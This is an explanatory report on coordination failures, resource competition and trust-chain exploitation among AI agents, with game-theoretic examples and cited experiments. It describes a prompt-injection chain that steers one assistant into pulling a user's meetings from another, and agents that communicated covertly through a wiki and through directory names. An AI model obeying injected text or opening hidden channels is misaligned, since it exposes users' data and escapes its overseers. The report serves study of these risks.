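# Coordination failures, resource competition and trust-chain exploitation among interacting AI agents

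## AI agents in a shared environment: the basic ideas

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by choosing actions and using tools. When several agents work in the same place, such as on one codebase or through one booking service, each agent's results depend partly on what the others do. The joint result can be bad even when no agent malfunctions. Agents may choose incompatible actions, or overload or use up a resource they all need. An attacker who gains control of one agent may also reach others through it. Research on these problems borrows heavily from game theory and computer security, which have long dealt with similar problems among people, firms and networked machines.

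### Agents and their principals

Unlike a chatbot that answers one question, an agent works in a loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), describes a system that plans how to make progress on its task, acts with the tools available, observes the outcome, and starts again. A large language model does the planning. The software around it, known as the harness, turns the model's output into actions, such as a web request or an edit to a file, and feeds the outcome back as new input. For example, an assistant told to book a table can find that one restaurant is full and try another without anyone having scripted the second attempt.

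Definitions of an AI agent differ in their details. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) broadly defines one as a compound software system that includes at least one AI model and takes actions within an environment. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents without choosing among the existing definitions. To be included, a system needed autonomy, the ability to break a complex goal into subgoals, tools that let it change its surroundings, and enough generality to handle vague instructions. In practice, it had to be able to make at least three tool calls on its own. Words like "plans" and "chooses" are shorthand in all this work. When Reid and colleagues write that an agent plans, they mean that it produces output we would associate with planning if a person had produced it.

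The principal is the person or organisation for whom an agent acts. The term comes from law and economics, where an agent by definition acts for someone else. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that computer scientists use "agent" more loosely, for anything that senses its environment and acts on it. An AI assistant is an agent in both senses.

An agent may get its immediate instructions from someone other than its principal. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request for its services, and in systems with many agents that user is often another agent. For example, a person might talk to a chatbot that consults an agent with specialised medical knowledge. The chatbot is then the medical agent's user, although the request arises from the person's need.

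### How agents affect one another

Agents can send messages, change an environment that others also use, and delegate, which means handing over a task and often some permissions with it.

Messages are the most visible channel but perhaps not the most common one. At the end of 2025, 20 of the 30 products in the index by Staufer and colleagues supported the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting an agent to outside tools and data, such as a calendar or a database. Only six supported the Agent-to-Agent protocol, a standard for messages between agents, and all six were platforms for businesses.

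Agents in a shared environment can affect one another without exchanging messages. An agent that edits a file, takes the last free appointment or fills a queue changes what every other agent finds there, and it may not know that the others exist.

Agents can also use a shared environment to exchange messages, even if no one planned for it. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) describes two incidents from 2026 involving agents that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had deployed on unrelated tasks with no approved way to communicate. In one, the agents left notes for each other on a dormant programming wiki. In the other, they used a shared store of software packages, after one agent noticed that it could create directories there and put text in their names.

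Unlike the other channels, delegation lets one agent expand another's authority, meaning what that agent is technically permitted to do. If a travel assistant asks a second agent to find a free afternoon and lets it read the user's calendar, the second agent gains access it did not have before.

### Teams and ecosystems

The simplest group of agents is a team with one owner. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the usual arrangement, in which a central agent, the orchestrator, splits a job into parts, assigns them to specialised agents and combines the results. The owner can rewrite any agent's instructions or shut the whole team down. An agent ecosystem is a looser group of many agents, often with different principals, that affect one another through messages or a shared environment. Usually nobody can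 rewrite the instructions of every agent in an ecosystem or shut them all down.

In a 2026 report, Reid and colleagues sort deployments by how much governance any two agents share. At one end, a single organisation governs all the agents. In the middle, several organisations accept common rules, such as those of a marketplace. At the other end, agents meet on the open internet, where an owner can control only its own agent and has to treat every other agent as unknown.

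Agents with the same owner do not necessarily work as a team, either. A company may run one assistant for the finance department and another for personnel. Each has its own continuing job, and both draw on the same limited resources, so in their daily behaviour they look more like agents with different owners.

The difference shows up in performance as well as in control. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by the company that makes the Claude models, agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool with defined inputs and outputs, but they have difficulty with long-lived peers that have their own goals and no clear rank. In August 2026, Anthropic described true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy". Similarly, when Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026, they heard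 that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents to one another. But assistants working for different employees already encountered each other in shared documents, calendars and code, and consumers' agents had begun to use services that companies ran for human customers.

### Two assistants and one service

Game theory describes encounters between agents by listing who chooses, what each can choose, and what payoff each gets. The payoff is a number that measures how well the outcome serves that agent's goal.

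Suppose two assistants, A and B, work for different people and query the same research database. Each chooses between light use, at 2 queries a minute, and heavy use, at 3. Answers arrive later when the database is busier, and late answers are worth less. Each query is worth 9 points, minus 1 point for every query the two assistants send in total that minute. If both choose light use, they send 4 queries worth 5 points each, and each assistant gets 10. If only one chooses heavy use, they send 5 queries worth 4 points each, so the heavy user gets 12 and the light user 8. If both choose heavy use, they send 6 queries worth 3 points each, and each assistant gets 9. The table shows A's payoff first.

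| | B: light use | B: heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| **A: light use** | 10, 10 | 8, 12 |
| **A: heavy use** | 12, 8 | 9, 9 |

An agent's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other agent does. A does better with heavy use whether B is a light user (12 against 10) or a heavy user (9 against 8). The same holds for B, so both end up in the bottom right cell.

That cell is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no single agent gains by changing only its own. In symbols, write s* for the set of choices and u for payoff. Then for every agent i and every alternative choice s_i,

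u_i(s_i*, s_−i*) ≥ u_i(s_i, s_−i*),

where s_−i* stands for what all the others are doing. In the table, an assistant that alone went back to light use would drop from 9 points to 8.

Both assistants would nevertheless prefer the top left cell, where each gets 10. A move from 9, 9 to 10, 10 is a Pareto improvement because it makes at least one agent better off and none worse off. An outcome that allows no such improvement lies on the Pareto frontier. Every cell except the equilibrium lies on it. This includes the two unequal cells, because any move away from 12, 8 leaves the heavy user with less, and the frontier does not take fairness into account.

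When B is a light user, A's third query earns 4 points and lowers the value of A's other two queries by 1 point each, for a net gain of 2. It also takes 2 points from B, which A's payoff doesn't reflect. When B then also sends a third query, B gains 1 point and A loses 3, so each ends up 1 point worse off than when both were light users. A game with this structure is a social dilemma, the subject of the next section.

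An equilibrium can also be a good outcome. If the database had spare capacity and every query kept its full 9 points, heavy use would still be the equilibrium, and each assistant would get 27 points, the best possible result.

### What "individually rational" means

Heavy use is the individually rational choice in the table, meaning only that it is the best choice given the agent's goal and information. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) takes this idea from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, in which a rational agent seeks the best outcome or, when the outcome is uncertain, the best expected outcome.

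A choice that is rational in this sense can still be unwise or bad for the user. The agent may have the wrong goal. If a developer scored assistants on the number of queries they sent, heavy use would be rational however long the user had to wait. Instructions can also be incomplete. Anthropic gives the example of "buy me new shoes", which any reasonable person would take to include a size and a budget. The agent may also have poor information. If assistant A never learned that B exists, it could choose sensibly and still be wrong about how fast the database will answer.

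I would not be safe, of course, to assume that real agents are rational even in this thin sense.

A payoff table shows which choice the incentives favour, but a language-model agent may not make that choice. Its behaviour can change when the wording of a request changes slightly, and an agent trained to be considerate may choose light use where the table predicts heavy use. Only experiments can show how a particular model responds to the incentives.

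The table shows that outcomes can be bad even when no agent is bad. The textbook section *Collective Action Problems* makes the general point that intelligent agents can act rationally and in their own interest, and together produce outcomes that none of them wants.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

In February 2025, more than forty researchers published *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which classifies what can go wrong among agents. It distinguishes three failure modes by whether we want the agents to cooperate and how far their objectives agree.

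Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same or nearly the same objective but still fail to choose compatible actions. Two members of a team that wins or loses together share an objective, but two agents competing for a prize only one can win do not, even though both want the prize.

Hammond and colleagues define conflict as any outcome off the Pareto frontier among agents with different but overlapping objectives. An outcome is off the frontier if another would have been better for some agents and worse for none. This definition covers wars and lawsuits, but also the two polite assistants in the bottom right cell of the table.

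Collusion is unwanted cooperation that harms somebody outside the group. The report's example is the German petrol market, where stations began widely adopting adaptive pricing software in 2017. In markets with two competitors, adoption raised margins by 28%, which suggests that the programs had adapted to each other at drivers' expense.

When objectives are completely opposed, one agent can gain only what another loses, so there is no cooperation to miss.

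Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. But they think conflict and collusion may get worse, because these problems come from the agents' objectives, and more capable agents pursue their objectives more effectively.

The report also names seven risk factors that can lead to any of these failures: information asymmetries, network effects (small changes in a network that alter the behaviour of the whole), selection pressures, destabilising dynamics such as feedback loops, difficulties of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that only the group has), and weaknesses in multi-agent security.

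Coordination failure here means an avoidable bad joint outcome of separately chosen actions, and it includes both miscoordination and conflict. Resource competition is mostly a form of conflict, and Hammond and colleagues list the depletion of a common natural resource among their examples of conflict. But it can also be miscoordination, as when ten agents with the same owner and the same goal jam a queue as thoroughly as ten rivals would.

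### Why compromise is a different kind of problem

A trust chain is a sequence of agents in which each acts on what the previous one tells it without checking where the request began. Exploiting a trust chain doesn't fit any of the three failure modes, and Hammond and colleagues treat it under security. They separate failures that arise when agents competently pursue their objectives from failures that arise from incompetence or vulnerability. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how large companies report AI risks, similarly divides multi-agent risks into those that come from incentives and those that come from the structure of the system, which include security vulnerabilities.

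The database example involved no fault and no attacker, but a trust chain does harm only after something has gone wrong at one link. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a web page, and assistant A reads it as a command. A then asks assistant B for its user's meeting list, and B complies because A has always been reliable. The attack can work even if the two assistants have identical goals, because it exploits their readiness to help each other. An accidental error can spread the same way if A misreads a figure and B relies on it.

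These problems need different remedies. Charging for each query might move both assistants to light use, but no change in payoffs would let B detect that the request for the meeting list began with a stranger. B would need a way to check where the request came from.

The categories are connected. Hammond and colleagues note that a security failure can itself lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion, for example when an attacker uses a hijacked agent to flood a service that others depend on.

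### How much evidence there is

There is little evidence of failures among interacting AI agents, and most of it comes from laboratories. Of the 13 case studies in Hammond and colleagues' report, seven were published results, three were the team's own experiments, and three were historical: the German petrol stations, the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, and automated military systems such as the Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" for nuclear retaliation. None of the historical cases involved agents built on language models. A year later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still judged that "empirical evidence remains limited" on novel behaviours among interacting agents, such as collusion or correlated failures.

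Anthropic's experiments also mostly put copies of Claude together, and copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same moment. Anthropic expects more variety in real deployments, where agents will have different backgrounds and makers. The experiments may therefore exaggerate failures that come from every agent doing the same thing, and they may also understate misunderstandings between unlike agents.

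Teams are easier to study than ecosystems because one developer holds all the records. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) draws on more than 1,600 annotated records of runs from seven software frameworks for building such teams. For agents that share an environment over months, the closest thing to field data is the AI Village, a public project in which 27 agents pursue goals for eight hours a day using their own computers, a group chat and email. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, calls it closer to a field site than a controlled experiment in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (2026). Observations from such a site can show that a behavior occurs, but they give little evidence of how often it would occur elsewhere.

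There have been few real incidents. The two that Simon describes involved large numbers of agents, but a single company had deployed all of them, and the investigators warned that their automated analysis might overstate how far the agents coordinated. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported concerns for 8 of the 30 products they examined, mainly involving prompt injection, in which an agent mistakes text it reads for an instruction. Those cases show an outsider steering one agent, but they provide much less evidence about what happens when other agents then trust that agent.

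The low count of known incidents is hard to interpret because it could reflect either little harm or little reporting. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes an agent ecosystem that generally lacks transparency and standard safety practices, and Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries they tried to fill in.

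## How individually rational choices leave every agent worse off

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by defecting, yet all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. Cooperating means giving up some individual benefit to help the group, and defecting means declining to do so. The two assistants that shared a research database faced this dilemma, and both ended up using the database heavily.

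The reasoning behind that result applies to any number of agents:

1. Defecting earns each agent more than cooperating, whatever the others do.
2. No agent can bind the others to cooperate.
3. Each agent chooses whatever earns it the most.
4. So every agent defects, although all of them would prefer that all cooperate.

Game theorists call the first premise strict dominance. One action strictly dominates another if it gives an agent a higher payoff whatever the other agents choose (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, *CoopEval*, 2026). The argument also implicitly assumes that the agents meet only once and that an agent cannot infer anything about the others' choices from its own. It does not cover agents that fail to help each other even when helping would not lower their own payoff, the subject of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) and of the next section.

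### The public goods game

The standard model of a social dilemma with more than two agents is the public goods game. Each of n agents holds one unit and either contributes it to a common project or keeps it. The project multiplies the contributions by a factor k and divides the result equally among all the agents, including those that gave nothing. If c agents contribute, each contributor gets kc/n and each free-rider gets kc/n + 1.

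*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao et al., 2026) sets k to 2. With four agents, the payoffs are as follows.

| Other agents that contribute | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

An agent gets half a unit more by free-riding than by contributing, however many of the others contribute. If all four contribute, each gets 2. If one free-rides, it gets 2.5 and the three contributors get 1.5 each. If all four free-ride, each gets 1.

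An agent's incentive to withhold a contribution depends on how much of it the agent would get back. Each contributed unit becomes 2 units, split n ways, so the contributor gets back 2/n, which is 0.5 with four agents, about 0.03 with 64, and less than 0.01 with 256. The net loss from contributing, 1 − 2/n, therefore rises from 0.5 towards 1 as the group grows, while each agent's payoff from universal cooperation stays at 2. With only two agents, a contributor gets its whole unit back, so the dilemma disappears.

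### When contributions must reach a threshold

In a collective risk dilemma, contributions help only if enough agents make them, just as a flood barrier keeps out no water if only half of it is built. In the version that Willis and colleagues use, each agent again keeps or gives up one unit. If at least half the agents give theirs up, the group averts a disaster and every agent receives 2. Otherwise, the contributors lose their unit and get nothing in return.

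With four agents, the threshold is two contributors. If exactly one of the other three contributes, the fourth agent's contribution meets the threshold and leaves it with 2, compared with 1 if it free-rides. In every other case, its contribution changes nothing for the group, and it does better to keep its unit. Free-riding is therefore usually, but not always, the best response, so the first premise of the argument fails here.

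The public goods game has one equilibrium, in which nobody contributes. The threshold game has that equilibrium too, with each agent getting 1, but it also has better ones in which exactly two of the four agents contribute. The contributors then get 2 each and the free-riders get 3. A contributor that quit would drop to 1, and a free-rider that joined in would drop to 2, so no agent gains by switching. There are six possible pairs of contributors among four agents, and about 1.8 × 10^18 possible groups if 32 of 64 agents must contribute. Every agent prefers any of these equilibria to universal free-riding, but the agents have to settle on one, and each would rather be among those that don't contribute.

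Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, make the disaster uncertain. Six players start with 40 units each and pay 0, 2 or 4 into a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool misses 120, all six lose their remaining units with probability p. If every player pays 20, the pool reaches the target and each keeps 20. If one player pays nothing instead, the pool falls short and that player keeps its 40 units only with probability 1 − p. Paying nothing then yields 4 units on average at p = 0.9, which is worse than paying, but 28 at p = 0.3, which is better. Huynh and colleagues prove that equilibria which reach the target exist only if p is at least one half. Nobody paying is an equilibrium for every p below 1.

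### Binding the others

The second premise fails when agents can make enforceable deals. Suppose the four agents in the public goods game accept a contract under which any free-rider pays 0.2 to each of the other three. A free-rider still gains an extra 0.5 but now pays 0.6 in penalties, so contributing becomes the dominant action.

Tewolde and colleagues tested contracts of this kind in four social dilemmas with six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash. The agents proposed the contracts and voted on them. On a scale where 0 is the payoff from universal defection and 1 is the payoff from universal cooperation, the models averaged 0.07 without any mechanism and 0.80 with contracts. They averaged 0.70 with mediation, in which agents may hand their decision to a third party whose rule they know in advance.

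Agents can also commit themselves by showing their code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each agent submits a program to play for it, and each program receives the other's source code before play begins. A program can then cooperate only if the other will.

These remedies require someone to collect the 0.2 and someone to guarantee that the program on display is the one that plays. Willis and colleagues consider a harder case, in which assistants for different users share a service that limits requests. The assistants do not know one another's identity and have no channel for negotiating, so the second premise is realistic for them.

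### Whether agents follow their own payoff

A language-model agent is much more likely to maximise its own payoff when told to. Tewolde and colleagues instructed every model to maximise its own points, and in one-shot dilemmas the newer models almost always defected, usually at a rate of 100%. Only GPT-4o, from 2024, still cooperated in about half of its choices, though it free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

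Huynh and colleagues first used a prompt that gave the player no goal. Four of their five models paid roughly the fair share at every positive level of risk, even when the risk was so low that the group would have done better paying nothing. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero. Payments at zero risk help nobody, so neither caution nor concern for the group can explain them. They look more like a habit of splitting a stated target equally.

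The researchers then added a sentence saying that only the player's own final cash mattered. At zero risk, Claude Haiku 4.5's average payment fell from 18.0 units to 0.3, and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's fell from 19.9 to 1.4, while Grok 4.20 kept paying almost everything it had. When there was any risk, Claude and Gemini still paid about 20 units despite this instruction.

Other results are equally hard to explain if agents simply follow payoffs. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, the two-player form of the social dilemma. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports a cooperative bias in 10 of 12 combinations of model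 and prompt. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) found that swapping the order in which a prompt listed two actions, without changing the payoffs, lowered one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points.

So the third premise fits many models poorly by default, but it fits recent models well when they are told to look after their own score. An assistant whose user has asked for the best possible deal is probably closer to a model given that instruction.

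### Reasoning models and free-riding

Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, so they might defect more than other models if careful calculation favors defection. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a public goods game where the agents could enforce a norm.

Seven agents running on the same model played a 15-round game. In each round, every agent joined one of two institutions and decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that institution's pool. Each pool grew by a factor of 1.6, and the institution's members shared it equally. In one institution, members then received another 20 tokens that they could keep or spend on rewarding and punishing each other. Each token spent on punishment took 3 tokens from its target. If everyone joined this institution and left the extra tokens unspent, each agent would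 earn 52 tokens a round if all contributed everything and 40 if all contributed nothing.

The table gives results for two of the four ordinary models and all the reasoning models. Free-riding means contributing 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free-riding | Chose the institution with sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% |
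| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 28% |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 48% |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 43% |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 100% |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 70% |

None of the four ordinary models free-rode. o1-mini mostly avoided the institution where others could punish it, and one of its explanations was that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff". Human players in the experiment that inspired this one contributed 18.3 tokens on average and punished more often than they rewarded, whereas all the language models preferred rewards.

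The contrast is striking but less clear-cut than the paper's title suggests. At medium effort, o3-mini never free-rode and always chose the institution with sanctions. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort each come from a single run.

Later results on newer models are mixed. Tewolde and colleagues found that models without reasoning now defect as well, but they gave the models a selfish instruction, whereas Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave them no goal. *The Memory Curse* (2026) compares the same models with and without reasoning. With reasoning, cooperation in a public goods game fell from 69.7% to 45.8% for Llama-4-Scout and from 9% to 4% for GPT-OSS-120B. But those figures come from a list of the game in which reasoning reduced each model's cooperation most, and some strong models cooperated 100% of the time in the public goods game with or without reasoning.

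In Affonso's data, the reasoning version of a model cooperated about as often as the ordinary version. Both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about 40% of the time, and those of Gemini 2.5 Flash differed by 2 percentage points. The developer made a much larger difference. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

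None of these studies repeats the choice between two institutions. The closest is *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), in which four agents could impose costly sanctions after each round. Cooperation did not improve at any model size, because the agents punished the wrong targets. The 2025 result is therefore best read as a finding about o1-mini and other models of its time, and it does not establish that reasoning makes models selfish.

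### Hundreds of agents, and users who copy success

The third premise could become true of a population even if most of its agents start out cooperative, because users may drop assistants that earn less and copy whatever works for others. Willis and colleagues first tested how large groups of agents behave, then simulated this process.

The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies in plain language and then translate each one into a short program. They requested a "collective" or "selfish" strategy, sometimes using one of three synonyms for either word. They collected 512 programs for each combination of model, game and strategy type, 9,216 in all. The games were the public goods game, the collective risk dilemma and a game about a shared renewable resource, which a later section covers.

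A program of this kind costs almost nothing to run, which makes large groups affordable. A developer can also read it before deployment. For example, a typical selfish program written by Claude defects in the first two rounds and the last one. In between, it contributes with some probability, but only after at least two others have. A typical collective program written by GPT contributes at first and then stops after any round in which fewer than half the group contributed. Each program learns how many others cooperated in each past round, but not which ones.

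In the first set of tests, Willis and colleagues put programs written by a single model into groups of 4, 16, 64 or 256 and varied the mix of collective and selfish programs. In the public goods game, welfare in the Claude and GPT groups collapsed when only around 40% of the programs were collective. Gemini's groups did well even when every program was selfish, because its selfish programs were much more likely to contribute in the opening round. In the collective risk dilemma, collective programs contributed more than the threshold required, so groups did best when only about half the programs were collective.

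The second set of tests simulated 512 users, each with one model and one instruction. In each generation, every user's assistant played at least four games, in random groups of either 4 or 64. Each user then looked at one other user and might copy that user's model and instruction. The probability of copying was 50% if the two had earned the same, and rose to 73% if the other user had earned more by the largest possible margin. The table shows the populations after 2,000 generations, averaged over 100 runs.

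| Game | Group size | Users with a collective instruction | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% |

Welfare runs from 0% for the lowest total payoff the game allows to 100% for the highest. In the public goods game with k = 2, this equals the share of choices that were contributions, so agents in the larger groups free-rode 96% of the time. The 23% in the last row means that large groups hardly ever averted the disaster in the collective risk dilemma, since universal free-riding among 64 agents would already give 24%. That baseline is above 0% because the worst outcome is to miss the threshold by one contribution, after many agents have contributed for nothing.

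It is unclear how much of this is due to group size itself, because Willis and colleagues kept the multiplier at 2 throughout their public goods experiments. Moving from 4 to 64 agents therefore also cut a contributor's own return from 0.5 to 0.03. A natural control would be to set the multiplier to half the group size, which would hold the return at 0.5.

The collective risk dilemma partly tests this explanation, because every agent receives the full benefit of 2 regardless of group size. Welfare still fell, so the shrinking return can't be the whole explanation. But a larger group also makes each agent's contribution less likely to decide whether the threshold is met. If each of the other agents contributes with a probability of one half, that chance is 38% in a group of 4 and 10% in a group of 64.

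Group size also matters for a reason that has little to do with the multiplier. If half the users are collective, about one in sixteen randomly formed groups of four will consist entirely of collective users. Such groups do very well, and others copy them. An all-collective group of 64 practically never forms by chance. Willis and colleagues think this is probably why cooperation survived better in small groups. I think cooperation is harder in large groups, and that the fixed multiplier makes the public goods figures look worse than size alone would.

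Huynh and colleagues also simulated imitation, but kept groups at six and varied the population size. When the whole population was one group, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to its partners. With 30 agents, it favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which contributes exactly its fair share, at moderate and high risk. Within a group, an agent that contributes less than its partners always ends up with more. In a wider population, members of groups that failed also compare themselves with members of groups that succeeded. These results at first look like the reverse of the other study's, but the two are consistent if cooperation does best in small groups drawn from a large population.

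Both simulations assume that users care only about payoffs and have no brand loyalty or switching costs. The selfish programs in Willis and colleagues' study were also written to selfish instructions, so the result shows which instructions spread, not how selfish the models are. The result also depends on how strongly users respond to success. When that response was a quarter of its original strength, welfare in the large public goods groups settled at 19%.

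### Repeated play and the folk theorem

Agents that meet again can give each other a reason to cooperate by responding to what others did before. The folk theorem formalizes this objection. In the version that Tewolde and colleagues prove, if every agent prefers an outcome to some equilibrium of the single game, the agents can sustain that outcome as an equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that the chance of a further round is always high enough.

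The simplest strategy that does this is the grim trigger: contribute until somebody free-rides, then free-ride for ever. Let δ be the probability of another round. In the four-agent public goods game, contributing for ever is worth 2/(1 − δ). Free-riding brings 2.5 now and 1 in each later round, which is worth 2.5 + δ/(1 − δ). Contributing is at least as good if

δ ≥ 1/3.

An agent that values later payoffs less than present ones needs a higher chance of another round to make cooperation worthwhile, so economists call this requirement a condition on patience.

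For n agents the condition becomes δ ≥ (n − 2)/(2(n − 1)). This threshold is 0.49 for 64 agents and never exceeds one half, so in theory group size is not much of an obstacle. But the trigger is fragile. If each agent fails to contribute by mistake 1% of the time, the chance of a round without mistakes is 96% for four agents, 53% for 64 and 8% for 256. A more forgiving strategy tolerates mistakes but also makes deliberate free-riding easier.

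Anonymity makes cooperation harder to sustain because an agent that sees only the number of contributors cannot single out a free-rider. It can withdraw its own contribution, but this also hurts everyone who contributed. If groups reshuffle, the free-rider may never meet its victims again. In Tewolde and colleagues' experiments, pairs and trios that played together repeatedly scored 0.59 on the scale from universal defection to universal cooperation. When partners changed every round and agents saw a record of each new partner's past play, the score was 0.32. With a longer record that also covered the partner's earlier partners, it fell to 0.23. In all these cases, the chance of another round was 0.8, which in theory is more than enough to sustain cooperation.

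Gossip is another way for agents to learn how a new partner has treated others. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner cooperated every time in two games with public gossip, but in other settings reasoning models mostly defected despite the gossip.

The theorem also requires that nobody knows which round is the last. If the agents do know, defection is the best choice in that round. Nobody then has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In Willis and colleagues' games, the programs knew there would be 20 rounds, so the theorem did not apply, and the selfish programs almost always defected at the end. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro began with 87% cooperation and finished with none. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the final round, compared with 10 to 20% typically for people.

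Current models seem to have the basic disposition that repeated cooperation needs. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that three reasoning models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. In Tewolde and colleagues' repeated games, selection by payoff raised the score from 0.59 to 0.99, the opposite of what imitation did in large anonymous groups. However, the folk theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, and universal defection is also an equilibrium of the repeated game.

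### Agents that make the same choice

Many agents run on the same model, which suggests another way out. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the two players are exact copies that face the same situation. Suppose both assistants at the research database are such copies. They will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are light use by both, worth 10 points each, and heavy use by both, worth 9 points each. An assistant with this information should apparently choose light use.

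Light use can have the higher expected payoff even if the copies are imperfect. If the other assistant matches the choice with probability q, the expected payoff is 10q + 8(1 − q) for light use and 9q + 12(1 − q) for heavy use, so light use is better when q is above 0.8. This calculation treats an agent's own choice as evidence about the other's. Evidential decision theory is the view that agents should decide this way.

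Causal decision theorists reject this calculation. The two assistants choose alike because they run on the same model, but neither choice causes the other. Heavy use earns each assistant more whatever the other does, so on this view each is right to choose it, even though both will end up with 9 points. Defenders of the evidential view answer that a theory of good decisions shouldn't predictably leave its followers worse off. Philosophers still disagree about whether an agent should hold the other's choice fixed while comparing its own options.

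In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), pairs of language model agents typically defected in the prisoner's dilemma, but they cooperated more when their prompt gave a higher score for how similar they were to each other. To rely on this in practice, an agent would need a trustworthy way to learn how similar its counterpart is.

Agents that think alike do not necessarily cooperate, since they can just as well all choose to defect. In August 2026, Anthropic described an iterated prisoner's dilemma in which the agents could communicate. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total rewards. The case shows that correlated choices, which tend to coincide because agents share a model, a prompt or information, can fail to produce cooperation even when the agents can talk. Anthropic devotes only one sentence to it and gives no figures,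 so it provides little evidence of how often this happens.

In the collective risk dilemma, agents that always make the same choice cannot reach the best outcome. Four identical agents get 2 each if they all contribute and 1 each if they all free-ride. The best outcome, an average of 2.5, requires two to contribute and two to free-ride.

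## Coordination failures among agents whose goals are compatible

In miscoordination, a group of agents misses the good outcome because their choices are incompatible. Unlike in a social dilemma, no agent gains by defecting.

Suppose two assistants at one company each write half of a report, and each must choose a file format, A or B. The halves can be combined only if the formats match.

| | Second assistant: A | Second assistant: B |
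|---|---|---|
| **First assistant: A** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| **First assistant: B** | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Both matching cells are Nash equilibria, because an assistant that alone switched formats would drop from 10 to 0. Neither has any reason to mislead the other, so one message ("I'm using A") would be enough for them to coordinate, without a contract to enforce it. Without a message, each has to guess, and if both choose at random, they match half the time and average 5 points. With 100 formats, they would match 1% of the time.

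Agents can also coordinate on the worse option. If the payoff for matching on B were only 6, both choosing B would still be an equilibrium. An assistant would expect to do better with A only if it thought the probability of the other choosing A was above 3/8.

### Focal points

People often solve coordination games without talking. For example, many people choose 1, 50 or 100 when asked to name the same number between 1 and 100 as a stranger. These options stand out to everyone for reasons unrelated to the payoffs, and the economist Thomas Schelling called them focal points.

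In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham had answered in an earlier experiment. Their measure is the probability that two randomly drawn players chose the same option, multiplied by the number of options, so random choice would score roughly 1. If seven of ten players choose one of four options and three choose another, the probability is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or 0.53, and the score is 2.1.

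The players received one of three instructions: pick an answer, guess what a partner would pick, or try to match a partner. When told only to pick, models agreed with one another more than people did. The models' lead shrank under the other two instructions, and on the Nottingham questions people were clearly better. Agreement under "pick" is weak evidence of coordination skill because that instruction does not mention a partner, so the agreement may only show that models resemble one another.

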